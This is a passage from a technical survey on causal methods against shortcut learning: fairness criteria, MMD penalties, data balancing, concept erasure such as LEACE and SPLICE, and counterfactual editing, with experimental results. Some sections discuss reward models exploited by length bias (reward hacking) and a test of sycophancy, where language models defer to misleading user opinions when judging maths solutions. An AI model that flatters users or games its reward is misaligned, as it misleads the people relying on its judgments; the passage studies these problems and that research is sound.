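| Selection on the inputs | A person's finances and group affect whether a bank has their records | Calibration |

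They tested this on census income data with a simulated protected group. For each kind of bias, a counterfactually fair predictor came within 0.004 of satisfying the matching criterion and missed each of the other two by at least 0.079.

Anthis and Veitch go further than Veitch and colleagues did in 2021, claiming that the matching criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, so a predictor that satisfies it must be fair. This equivalence relies on an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that happen to cancel exactly. The reviewers who mention price only when pleased or only when annoyed are an example of such cancellation.

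Faithfulness is often a sensible assumption about nature, where exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It is much less plausible for a model trained to meet the criterion, because training may produce the cancellation.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the idea, linked it to demographic parity under particular assumptions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) treated the two as nearly the same. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects this with a counterexample in which the prediction is a person's score relative to the average and spread of their own group.

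With normally distributed scores, these predictions have the same distribution in each group, so demographic parity holds. But a person who is well above average in one group might have been only average in the other. This depends on how the person's two possible scores correlate, which nobody can measure because each person has only one of them. If group membership added the same amount to everyone's score, relative standing would never change and the predictor would be fair. Silva points out that even an experiment could not confirm that it does.

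The converse is more useful, although it also depends on the graph. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in its model of university admissions when there is no confounding. Under that model, a statistical test that rejects parity therefore also rejects counterfactual fairness, but finding no violation does not show that the decisions were fair.

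## Training penalties matched to the causal graph

An independence condition such as f(X) ⊥ Z describes a finished model. To train a model that meets it, a developer can measure how far the current predictions are from independence and add a penalty for the difference:

average loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's strength. Veitch and colleagues and several later papers use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for the penalty. MMD finds the function, within a class of smooth functions, whose average differs most between two groups of predictions. In practice no search is needed, only a kernel, which scores the similarity of two predictions from 1 (identical) down towards 0 (far apart). Then

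MMD² = average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

For example, suppose a model predicts 0.2 and 0.8 for two negative reviews, and 0.5 for both of two positive ones. Both groups average 0.5, so comparing averages would show no difference. With the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/0.18), the average similarity is 0.57 within the first group, 1 within the second and 0.61 between them, so MMD² is about 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35. MMD² would be zero if the predictions for the two groups had the same distribution.

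When Y and Z each take two values, the two independence conditions become these penalties:

- **Marginal penalty, for f(X) ⊥ Z:** MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1))
- **Conditional penalty, for f(X) ⊥ Z | Y:** MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1))

Each penalty suits the graphs that imply its condition. The marginal penalty is for causal tasks with confounding, while the conditional penalty is for anti-causal tasks and for causal tasks that have selection but no confounding and a purely spurious association. When Z is continuous, as length is, *Beyond Reward Hacking* sorts the examples into bins by Z and adds up the MMD for every pair of bins, so ten bins require 45 comparisons.

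### First tests of the choice rule

Veitch and colleagues tested the rule by training BERT, a language model from 2018, with each penalty at strengths from 0 to 128. They first created an artificial shortcut by giving each of 100,000 Amazon clothing reviews a random Z and marking it with one of two meaningless endings on common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". The label Y was whether the review gave four or five stars, which makes the task anti-causal. They then sampled the reviews so that Y and Z agreed only 30% of the time.

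Because the researchers had created Z, they could swap the endings to obtain the exact counterfactual review. The swap changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the conditional penalty, which matches the graph, and as few as 2.8% with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only with very low accuracy.

Next, they built two tasks from ordinary reviews, with sentiment as Z. In the causal task, the model predicted whether readers had found a review helpful, and they set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews to correlate sentiment with helpfulness. In the anti-causal task, the model predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which boots, for example, usually lack. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives and recorded how much the predictions changed.

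In both tasks, the matching penalty made the model less sensitive to the swap. The marginal penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive to it, so a developer who chose the wrong penalty would have strengthened the dependence they were trying to remove.

This may be because the data was sampled so that only 30% of the positive reviews were for products tagged "Clothing", compared with 70% of the negative ones. A model could therefore reduce the marginal penalty by treating positive adjectives as a sign of clothing, but swapping the adjectives would then change its predictions.

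The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed. As the agreement between sentiment and the label rose from 30%, the accuracy of ordinarily trained models fell sharply, and was worse than chance at 80% in the causal task. Models trained with the matching penalty lost much less accuracy, though they were somewhat less accurate at 30%, where the correlation was still useful.

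The last test used MNLI, where the correlation between negation words and contradictions was already in the data. Veitch and colleagues measured accuracy for each combination of label and negation. The conditional penalty greatly raised the lowest of these accuracies, with only a small loss of overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not raise the lowest accuracy. Following the rule therefore led to the better penalty each time, though in all these tasks the researchers had good reason to be confident about the graph.

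### Other kinds of link

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that no single independence condition is right for every graph. They considered features that are unrelated to the label, caused by it, linked to it by a shared cause, or linked to it by selection. In their framework, a developer needs to know only which of these relationships applies, not the full graph.

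One experiment compared four penalties on small NORB, a set of images of toys. The lighting (Z) depended on the type of toy (Y), and each domain contained different toys.

| Where the penalty compared lighting conditions | Accuracy in a new domain |
|---|---|
| Across all images | 72.7% |
| Within each domain | 76.2% |
| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and domain | 85.4% |

Only the last penalty matches the graph. The domains contain different toys, so comparing within a label alone can mix up differences between toys with differences in lighting. On coloured digits, where every domain has the same kinds of digit, adding the domain to the comparison made little difference (70.4% against 69.7%).

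All four penalties did better than ordinary training, which scored 65.5%. This result may make the wrong penalties look safer than they are, because Kaur and colleagues tuned every method on data that resembled the new domain. When they made a wrong penalty stronger, accuracy fell below 40%. A developer without such data might not notice that the penalty was too strong.

### Weighting the data before applying the penalty

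Makar and colleagues take another approach to anti-causal tasks in which Y and Z are correlated but neither causes the other. Instead of comparing examples within each label, they weight the data so that the marginal penalty becomes correct. Their method has three steps:

1. **Weight the examples.** Give each example the weight u(y, z) = P(Y = y) P(Z = z) / P(Y = y, Z = z), which makes Y and Z independent in the weighted data.
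2. **Train with a penalty.** Minimize the weighted loss plus α × MMD², where α is the penalty's strength and MMD² compares the model's internal representations for Z = 0 and Z = 1, using the same weights.
3. **Select a model in two stages.** Using held-out data, discard every model whose MMD differs significantly from zero. Then choose the best performer among the rest.

Suppose that in a set of bird photographs, half show water birds, half have a water background, and bird and background match in 90% of them.

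| Bird and background | Share of data | Share if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 45% | 25% | 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 |
| Land bird on land | 45% | 25% | 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 |
| Water bird on land | 5% | 25% | 0.25/0.05 = 5 |
| Land bird on water | 5% | 25% | 0.25/0.05 = 5 |

A land bird on water counts nine times as much as one on land, and each combination of bird and background makes up a quarter of the weighted data.

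Without these weights, the marginal penalty would be high even for a perfect classifier, because it would label 90% of the photographs with water and 10% of those without as "water bird". In the weighted data, it labels half of each group as "water bird", so its penalty is zero. Makar and colleagues prove that, for linear models, requiring an MMD of zero on unweighted, correlated data excludes the best risk-invariant predictor.

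Weighting would be enough with unlimited data, because the background is useless for prediction once it is independent of the bird. When data is limited, the result depends heavily on a few rare photographs, and the penalty makes it vary less.

The two-stage selection guards against models that satisfy the penalty on their training examples but still depend on Z in new ones. But an MMD estimate that does not differ significantly from zero doesn't prove independence. The noisier the estimate, the more easily a model that still uses Z will pass.

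### How the penalty can save data

The penalty can help even if Y and Z are unrelated in the training data. In a small sample, some backgrounds will appear more often with some birds by chance, and an ordinary model may learn these coincidences. The penalty rules out models that use the background without ruling out the best model.

Makar and colleagues show this for linear models with weight vector w. Let Δ be the difference between the average inputs with Z = 0 and Z = 1. If MMD is at most τ, the component of w along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖, so when τ is small, the model can make little use of Z.

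They then bound the model class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random noise. The lower it is, the less data training should need. Let A be the maximum length of w, B₁ the maximum length of the input along Δ, B₂ its maximum length in all other directions, and n the number of examples. The bounds are

without the penalty: A√(B₁² + B₂²) / √n

with the penalty: (A·B₂ + τ·B₁/‖Δ‖) / √n.

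If B₁ = 4, B₂ = 3 and τ = 0, the bounds are 5A/√n and 3A/√n, so the penalized model would reach the same bound with 36% as many examples. The actual saving could differ because both figures are upper limits. Based on the formulas, the penalty should help most when Z has a large effect on the input, for example when Z is a background that fills most of a photograph.

One experiment supports this. When Makar and colleagues trained models on photographs in which the type of bird was unrelated to the background, models with their penalty did better than ordinary models, even on test data that resembled the training data. But they had selected backgrounds that were clearly land or water. With the full set of backgrounds, which included lakes that mostly reflected the surrounding trees, no method was clearly best.

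### Results on birds and chest X-rays

In the main bird experiment, Makar and colleagues pasted gulls and warblers onto backgrounds that matched 90% of the time. Over 20 repetitions, the full method was the most robust, especially when the match rate at deployment was far from 90%. Removing parts of the method showed that the weighted penalty contributed most and that two-stage selection added a smaller improvement. With a strictly enforced but unweighted penalty, the model was fairly stable across backgrounds but performed poorly on all of them.

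They then trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as Z. They left out many women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women in the training data had the disease and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, sex and pneumonia were unrelated. The table gives the average AUC over five repetitions.

| Method | AUC with shift | AUC without shift |
|---|---|---|
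| Weights, marginal penalty and two-stage selection | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Conditional penalty, no weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Marginal penalty, no weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights alone | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The 0.13 advantage over ordinary training probably exaggerates the benefit. Ordinary training should do well when the correlation stays the same, yet it scored only 0.71, and its results varied widely between repetitions. The 0.06 advantage over weights alone is a better guide to what the penalty added. The full method's AUC still fell by 0.10 under the shift, which suggests that the network still relied partly on sex.

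The conditional penalty also matches the graph, but it did worse than the full method. Makar and colleagues attribute this to the penalty being hard to estimate from small batches (the groups of examples used for each training update).

### Many candidate shortcuts

Hospitals often record dozens of facts about each patient, and a developer may not know which of them could become shortcuts. Zheng and Makar, in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, narrow down the candidates for anti-causal tasks. Their example is detecting diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. The type of camera affects the photograph and may correlate with the disease, so it is a possible shortcut. A patient's sugar intake may also correlate with the disease, but if it affects the retina only by causing the disease, the photograph contains no separate trace of it for the model to use.

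A recorded fact therefore stays on the list only if it correlates with the label when all the other recorded facts are held fixed, and with the image when the label and the other facts are held fixed. Testing the second condition on raw images is unreliable because they contain so many pixels. Zheng and Makar instead train a model on half of the data to predict the recorded facts from the image, then use its predictions in place of the image when running the test on the other half.

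An experiment tested this method on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and an artificial camera defect, and ten other factors that affected the label but not the image. The method found exactly the two shortcuts in all ten repetitions, while testing the raw images found both in only one.

A shorter list of facts also makes weighting more practical. Two yes-or-no facts and a yes-or-no label have only eight possible combinations, while 12 facts and a label have 8,192, many of which will have no examples.

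Zheng and Makar also extend the weights and the penalty to features with many values. To get the weights, they shuffle the labels among the examples and train a classifier to tell real label-feature pairs from shuffled ones. Pairs more typical of the shuffled data get larger weights. They replace MMD with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel-based measure of dependence that doesn't require two groups to compare.

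They tested their method on retinal photographs with five grades of disease and an artificial camera defect, reversing the correlation between the defect and the disease at deployment. Its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training and 0.68 for weights alone. The gain is about the same size as the result's standard error (0.026), though they describe it as a vast improvement.

### How the penalties fail

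Weighting becomes unreliable when some combinations of Y and Z are rare. A common measure of this loss of reliability is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 1,000 balanced examples, the effective sample size is 360 if Y and Z agree 90% of the time. At 99% agreement it falls to about 40, because the ten rare examples each have a weight of 50 and largely determine the result. If Y and Z always agree, there are no examples of the missing combinations to weight.

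Rare combinations are also a problem for the conditional penalty, which has to compare them within each batch. At 90% agreement, a batch of 16 examples has a 44% chance of containing no water bird on land. In Makar and colleagues' bird experiment, the conditional penalty was much less accurate than their own method at this batch size. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024, which would contain about 51 examples of each rare combination. This may partly explain why the conditional penalty worked so well for them.

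All these methods need Z to be labelled in the training data, but not at deployment. Labelling each example with its source, or domain, instead may not work. On digits whose colour was a shortcut, Kaur and colleagues found that a conditional penalty that compared domains gave 29.4% accuracy, no better than ordinary training (30.9%). Their own penalty, which compared colours within each label and domain, gave 70.4%. The domains differed in how strongly colour correlated with the label, but making predictions similar across domains didn't stop the model from using colour.

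A wrong graph can lead to the wrong penalty, as the clothing-tag experiment showed, or to a penalty where none is needed. If Z causes the label, as age can cause heart disease, none of these penalties is appropriate under a population shift, because the model should use Z.

Even a penalty that matches the causal graph can be too strong. A model that gives every input the same answer has a penalty of zero under any graph, so the penalty alone can't show whether training is working. On MNLI, Veitch and colleagues found that very strong penalties produced such a model, and its accuracy fell to zero for some combinations of label and negation.

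### Recent results on medical images

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several penalties on chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the label and sex as Z. The label and Z matched in 95% of the training images and 5% of the test images. The researchers tried each method with and without rebalancing, which repeats examples of the rare combinations for much the same purpose as Makar and colleagues' weights.

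| Penalty | AUC without rebalancing | AUC with rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| MMD | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All of these methods except adversarial training split the model's representation into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalize dependence between the parts. If disease and sex are strongly correlated, two accurate parts have to be dependent, so the penalty discourages accuracy. This would explain why distance correlation, a general measure of dependence, was useful only after rebalancing, but not why mutual information, another such measure, worked as well without rebalancing as with it.

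The low scores for MMD are not evidence against the penalties described above, because Müller and Berens used MMD to match the distributions of the two parts of the representation, not to compare patients of different sexes. Two variables can have the same distribution without being independent. For example, a coin toss and a copy of its result have identical distributions, but each determines the other.

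On these X-rays, adding the distance correlation penalty improved on rebalancing alone by only 0.01, but on retinal scans with an artificial shortcut, the improvement was from 0.90 to 0.98. Whether a penalty is worth adding when training on balanced data therefore seems to depend on the task.

### Recent results on reward models

*Beyond Reward Hacking* applied both MMD penalties to reward models built on Llama-3, a language model with eight billion parameters. The version of BERT that Veitch and colleagues used has about 110 million. In one experiment, a chatbot classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table gives its accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept, averaged over three concepts for each source.

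| Source of reviews | No penalty | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB | 74% | 88% | 58% |
| Amazon | 67% | 65% | 82% |

Neither penalty was consistently better, and the conditional one made results much worse on IMDB. The rule for choosing between them doesn't explain this. For a reward model, the label is which answer people prefer, and the training data paired every review with both the right answer and the wrong one. The concept was therefore unrelated to the label, and an accurate reward model could have satisfied both conditions. The differences may come from penalty strength or unstable training, so a developer would need to compare both penalties with ordinary training on each dataset.

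Other designs are meant to produce the same independence without relying on a simple penalty. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports that its reward model gave nearly the same average score to mathematical answers of different lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. This result is a success only if an answer's length has no bearing on its quality.

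Reward models also have a problem that classifiers do not. A penalty can make scores independent of length, for example, among the answers in the training data, but a chatbot trained to earn high scores then writes different answers, for which the independence may not hold. Lamparth and colleagues prove that three kinds of correction can produce the same results on the original answers, even if the true quality of every answer is known: one that works, one that moves the bias to another feature, and one that removes too much. They found that none of the 30 published works they examined on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that its correction had succeeded.

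## Balancing data, erasing a concept and editing inputs

Penalties change what a model optimizes during training. Developers also correct models by changing the training data, the model's internal representation or the input. They can apply these three corrections without a causal graph, so they can easily overlook that each suits only some graphs.

### What balancing does

Balancing makes Y and Z independent in the training data. A developer can drop examples of the common combinations of Y and Z, repeat examples of the rare ones, or weight the examples, as Makar and colleagues do before adding their penalty. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, write the result of all these methods as

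Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) × P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

Balancing the labels alone does not achieve this, and it can make Z less balanced than before. Suppose that a quarter of the patients in a dataset are sick, and that all of the sick patients and a third of the healthy ones are women. Half of all the patients are therefore women. If the developer rebalances the dataset to include equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, two-thirds will be women.

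Balancing assumes that the link between Z and Y won't be useful at deployment. If Z causes the label, that assumption is usually wrong. In the earlier example, heart disease affected 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, and the two groups were the same size. Balancing would give both groups a rate of 12.5%, so a model trained on the balanced data would underestimate the risk for older patients and overestimate it for younger ones.

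### Balancing on four graphs

Schrouff and colleagues tried balancing on tasks with four different causal graphs. In three of them, a network classified handwritten digits as low (below 5) or high, and Z controlled whether the top of the image contained red or blue noise. In the fourth, a model predicted from a review's text whether readers had found it helpful. Z was one of two meaningless endings added to common words, and a hidden variable influenced both Z and the label.

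The table gives each model's accuracy on its own training distribution and on new data where Z was unrelated to the label. The worst group is the combination of Y and Z with the lowest accuracy in the new data.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy, training distribution | Accuracy, new data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, purely spurious link | Original | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Digits, purely spurious link | Balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
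| Reviews (causal task) | Only labels balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Reviews (causal task) | Balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |
| Digits with a second correlated factor | Balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Digits with a mixed feature | Balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

Balancing worked well in the first digit task, whose causal graph is anti-causal with a purely spurious link. Schrouff and colleagues prove that for this graph, the best predictor on the balanced data is also the best risk-invariant predictor under an association shift.

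For the reviews, they conclude that balancing gave an invariant model but not the best one, citing the fall in accuracy from 0.658 to 0.574. That comparison exaggerates the loss, because the higher-scoring model was still benefiting from the shortcut. On new data, where the shortcut was useless, the balanced model did slightly better. Models trained with a marginal penalty give stronger evidence that balancing reduces accuracy. At the same penalty strength, models trained on the original data were more accurate than those trained on balanced data, however strongly Z and the label were linked in the test set.

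In the third digit task, each image also had a green cross on the left or right, and the cross's position was correlated with the label. Balancing the digits against the noise did not remove this correlation, and the network relied on the cross.

The mixed feature was noise that was blue if the digit was high or Z was 1, and red otherwise, so every red image in the balanced data showed a low digit. In the new data, the colour no longer depended on the digit, and the network misclassified essentially every high digit with red noise. This was a harsh test, because the training data contained no such images. It also changed how Y and Z produce the input, which goes beyond an association shift. If the colour had still depended on the digit and Z in the same way, red would have remained a sure sign of a low digit, as white fur was of a hare. Blue would still have been unreliable, because the share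 of blue images that show a low digit depends on how often low digits have Z = 1.

Combining a conditional penalty with the balanced data greatly improved worst-group accuracy in the mixed case. When the second factor was present, the same penalty lowered that accuracy to chance, probably because the network came to rely entirely on the cross.

### Why balancing does not delete an arrow

In the first digit task, balancing is equivalent to deleting the arrows that link Z to Y and leaving the rest of the graph alone. This is not true for the reviews, whose graph is N → Y ← C → Z. As before, N is the part of the input that Z does not influence and C is a hidden common cause. Balancing selects examples according to Y and Z. Y is a collider on the path between N and Z, so selecting on it opens that path.

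In the earlier causal example, N equalled 1 in half of the reviews, whether positive or negative. Balancing makes half of each group helpful. It doesn't change how common N = 1 is among helpful reviews (64% of positive ones, 83% of negative ones) or among the others (17% and 36%), so the share of reviews with N = 1 becomes

positive reviews: 0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 17% ≈ 40%

negative reviews: 0.5 × 83% + 0.5 × 36% ≈ 60%.

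Balancing removed the correlation between sentiment and helpfulness but created one between sentiment and N. Sentiment also still helps predict helpfulness even when N is known. Among balanced reviews with N = 1, 79% of positive reviews are helpful, compared with 70% of negative ones. The model's yes-or-no answers would depend only on N, but its probabilities would still vary with sentiment.

Balancing the data can interfere with a penalty. The marginal penalty, which suits a causal task with confounding, requires predictions to be independent of Z. In the original data, a model can meet that requirement and use N freely, but in the balanced data it has to give up some of N. Schrouff and colleagues observed this conflict in the review task. A strong enough penalty on the original data made accuracy nearly constant as the link between Z and the label varied, but moderate penalties on the balanced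 data made accuracy less stable.

If the task is causal and has a confounder, the developer should therefore apply the penalty to the original data. In an anti-causal task, balancing leaves N independent of Z, so Makar and colleagues can combine weights with a marginal penalty.

When the causal graph is uncertain, the pattern of failures may offer clues about it. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where about half of the women but only 7% of the men were blond. Balancing hair colour and gender raised the worst group's accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67, still far below the overall accuracy of 0.84. Starting from a network already trained on other images raised both accuracies but did not clearly make the errors more equal between men and women. A conditional penalty on the original data lowered the worst group's accuracy to 0.15. These results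 resemble those from the digit task with the green cross, so they suspect a second correlated factor. The diagnosis is tentative because they found no other attribute with a strong correlation.

### Linear erasure in two dimensions

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, and bases its prediction on those numbers. Concept erasure edits the numbers so that a classifier can't recover Z from them. The network doesn't need retraining, which makes the method attractive for large models.

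An early method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to detect Z, removes the direction it uses, and repeats. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced this repeated training with a formula. They prove that no linear classifier can predict Z better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of Z, or equivalently, every number in the representation has zero covariance with Z. Their method, also called LEACE, meets this condition with the smallest possible average squared change to the representation.

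A small anti-causal example shows what this removes. Let Y and Z each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let them agree 90% of the time, so that their covariance is 0.8. The representation has two numbers:

x₁ = Y + e₁

x₂ = Z + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that used only x₁ would be right 98% of the time and would ignore Z completely, so x₁ is exactly what the developer wants to keep.

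But x₁ has a covariance of 0.8 with Z, because Y does. The covariance of x₂ with Z is 1. The only combination of the two with zero covariance, apart from multiples of it, is

u = x₁ − 0.8x₂ = Y − 0.8Z + e₁ − 0.8e₂.

Only this information survives linear erasure. The average of u is 0.2 when Y and Z are both +1, and −0.2 when both are −1. The noise in u has a standard deviation of 0.64, so the values of u overlap heavily for most cases with different labels.

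| How often Y and Z agree | Accuracy with x₁ | Accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 98% | 66% |
| 50% | 98% | 81% |
| 10% | 98% | 96% |

Erasure has lowered accuracy everywhere, and accuracy still depends on the link between Y and Z. Changing Z from −1 to +1 now lowers u by 1.6, so the model uses Z in the opposite direction from an ordinary model. The marginal penalty caused the same problem in the anti-causal clothing task, because both corrections require independence from Z across all cases, while the graph implies it only among cases with the same label.

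Erasure suits a causal task with confounding. If x₁ recorded N instead of Y, it would have no covariance with Z, and erasure would not change it. A developer may also want to remove Z for reasons other than robustness, such as privacy or a demand for demographic parity, even though doing so lowers accuracy.

### Erasing within each label

In the example, comparing only cases with the same label fixes the problem. Among cases with Y = +1, those with different values of Z differ in x₂ but not in x₁, and the same holds for Y = −1. Erasing that difference removes x₂ and keeps x₁.

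He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, developed this into a method called TC-LEACE. They also prove that the conflict between the two kinds of erasure is general. Suppose that, for each label, the average representation is the same for both values of Z (coded here as 0 and 1, like Y). The overall difference between the two Z groups is then

[P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)] × (average for Y = 1 − average for Y = 0).

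Complete erasure requires this product to be zero, so either Y and Z are unrelated or the average representation is the same for both labels. In the second case, a linear classifier cannot predict Y from the representation.

Their concern is privacy. A hospital might want to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, without revealing which patients had a chest drain. After LEACE, the drain was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though someone trying to infer the drains from the representations alone did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost in detecting collapsed lungs, while keeping this leak within a preset margin of LEACE's.

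Within-label erasure requires knowing Y and Z for the data used to fit it, but not for new cases. In the two-number example, a developer could get the same result by fitting ordinary LEACE on balanced data, where x₁ no longer covaries with Z.

### Variants that try to keep label information

Other recent methods still erase Z outright but try to preserve information about the label Y. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLICE, which removes all covariance between the representation and Z while leaving the representation's covariance with Y unchanged.

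That does not restore lost information. In the example, SPLICE can keep only u, like LEACE, so it preserves the covariance with Y by stretching u, which also stretches the noise. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if a developer refits a linear final layer without regularization (a penalty on large weights). In their tests on biographies and toxic comments, however, they refitted the final layer with regularization, and SPLICE did better than LEACE, especially when Y and Z were strongly correlated.

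The choice also matters when nobody refits the model, as with most language models. Holstege and colleagues tested whether Llama models would continue a sentence about a worker with "he" or "she". They wanted to remove the influence of stereotypes (a plumber is probably a man) but keep the influence of facts (a waitress is a woman). The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he", so 1 means no influence.

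| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE did, but it raised that influence well above its original level in one model and left it below that level in the other. Preserving a covariance therefore does not necessarily preserve a model's behaviour.

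More flexible classifiers can also still recover Z after linear erasure, since two groups can have the same average and still differ in other ways. Nonlinear methods aim to make the representation fully independent of Z. A representation that is the same for every input would satisfy that, as *MUtE* (2026) points out, so these methods need a second objective to preserve information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found a trade-off between erasing the concept and preserving information on all its benchmarks. Past a certain point, stronger erasure hid little more of the concept but made the representation much less useful.

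One way to protect the label is to use it during erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that doing so removed information about race from representations of social media posts with little loss on the main task. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use no task labels. They train one network to produce a representation independent of Z and another to rebuild the original from that representation and Z, so the representation has to keep everything else. Their guarantee assumes that everything else is independent of Z, which is false whenever the input contains information about a label correlated with Z. They acknowledge that it is then impossible to both erase Z perfectly and preserve everything else perfectly, though small violations of the assumption did little damage in their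 simulation.

If Y and Z agree 90% of the time and each value is equally common, predictions that are fully independent of Z can be right at most 60% of the time on that data, even if the input reveals Y perfectly. This limit applies to every method, because the label is positive in 90% of cases with one value of Z and 10% of cases with the other, while the model has to predict "positive" equally often for both. Better methods can only reduce further losses of accuracy. In one test on online comments, the method in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tied with the strongest competing method when label and concept were unrelated, and had higher worst-group accuracy at every stronger correlation.

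### Training on edited copies

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training examples with Z changed and the label unchanged. For example, a developer might copy each biography of a male lawyer, change the name and pronouns to a woman's, and keep the label "lawyer".

If every example appears once with each value of Z, then Z is independent of both Y and N in the enlarged dataset. In the review example, N would still equal 1 in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, and sentiment would give a model no further information once it had N. Editing therefore sets Z from outside and deletes the arrows into Z, which is what people often expect balancing to do.

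The unstated assumption is that changing Z would not change the label. This holds in an anti-causal task if Z does not affect Y, and in a causal task if the edit changes nothing that influences the label. It fails for the word "not" when the task is to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, because deleting the word may change the correct answer and leave the edited copy with the wrong label. It also fails if age causes a disease and the developer edits a patient's scan to look older but keeps the original diagnosis.

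Some ways of altering data leave correlations intact. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, consider images of digits in which, for example, a 1 is usually white on a green background. Rotating an image keeps the digit's shape and colours together. So does making new images from patches of old ones, because each patch still combines part of a digit with its usual colours. Changing the digit's shape and label while keeping both colours breaks the digit's correlations with both, so a developer doesn't need a separate edit for each colour.

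### Why the log-odds split

The prediction-time method of Matton and colleagues uses edits without any retraining, averaging the model's predictions over versions of the text with different values of Z. It relies on a property of anti-causal tasks. If N and Z are independent given Y, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y=1 | N, Z) / P(Y=0 | N, Z) = [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] × [P(N | Y=1) / P(N | Y=0)] × [P(Z | Y=1) / P(Z | Y=0)].

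The first two factors on the right multiply to the odds of Y = 1 given N alone. Taking logarithms,

log-odds given N and Z = log-odds given N + λ(Z), where λ(Z) = ln [P(Z | Y=1) / P(Z | Y=0)].

The first term depends only on the core content and the second only on Z. In the earlier worked example, the first term is 1.39 and the second is +2.20 or −2.20, which gives the probabilities of 97% and 31%.

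Changing Z thus shifts the log-odds of every text by the same amount. A text with stronger core content than another has a higher prediction at each value of Z, and so a higher average over Z whenever both texts use the same weights. Equal weights therefore rank texts as well as the best risk-invariant predictor does.

To get the probabilities right too, Matton and colleagues estimate the best weights from the probability the language model assigns to each version of the text. On the occupation test described below, these weights did better than equal weights for models fine-tuned (given further training) on both texts and labels, with an AUC of 0.930 against 0.913. They did much worse for models fine-tuned only to produce the labels (0.814 against 0.945), because those models' text probabilities did not reflect the same link between Z and Y. Three checks on unlabelled data help a developer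 decide which weights to use, with equal weights as the fallback.

### The sycophancy and occupation tests

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Matton and colleagues asked six open-weight language models to judge 2,600 solutions to maths problems, half of them correct. After each solution, the user said that it was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they were unsure. In the main test, these opinions were misleading, and the user called 95% of the correct solutions incorrect.

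In the occupation test, the models had to tell from a short biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, and Z was gender. The table shows the average AUC before and after averaging with equal weights. The fine-tuned models were trained only to produce labels, on data in which Z strongly predicted the label.

| Test | Z misleading | Z uninformative | Z informative |
|---|---|---|---|
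| Maths, not fine-tuned | 0.113 → 0.609 | 0.549 → 0.609 | 0.948 → 0.609 |
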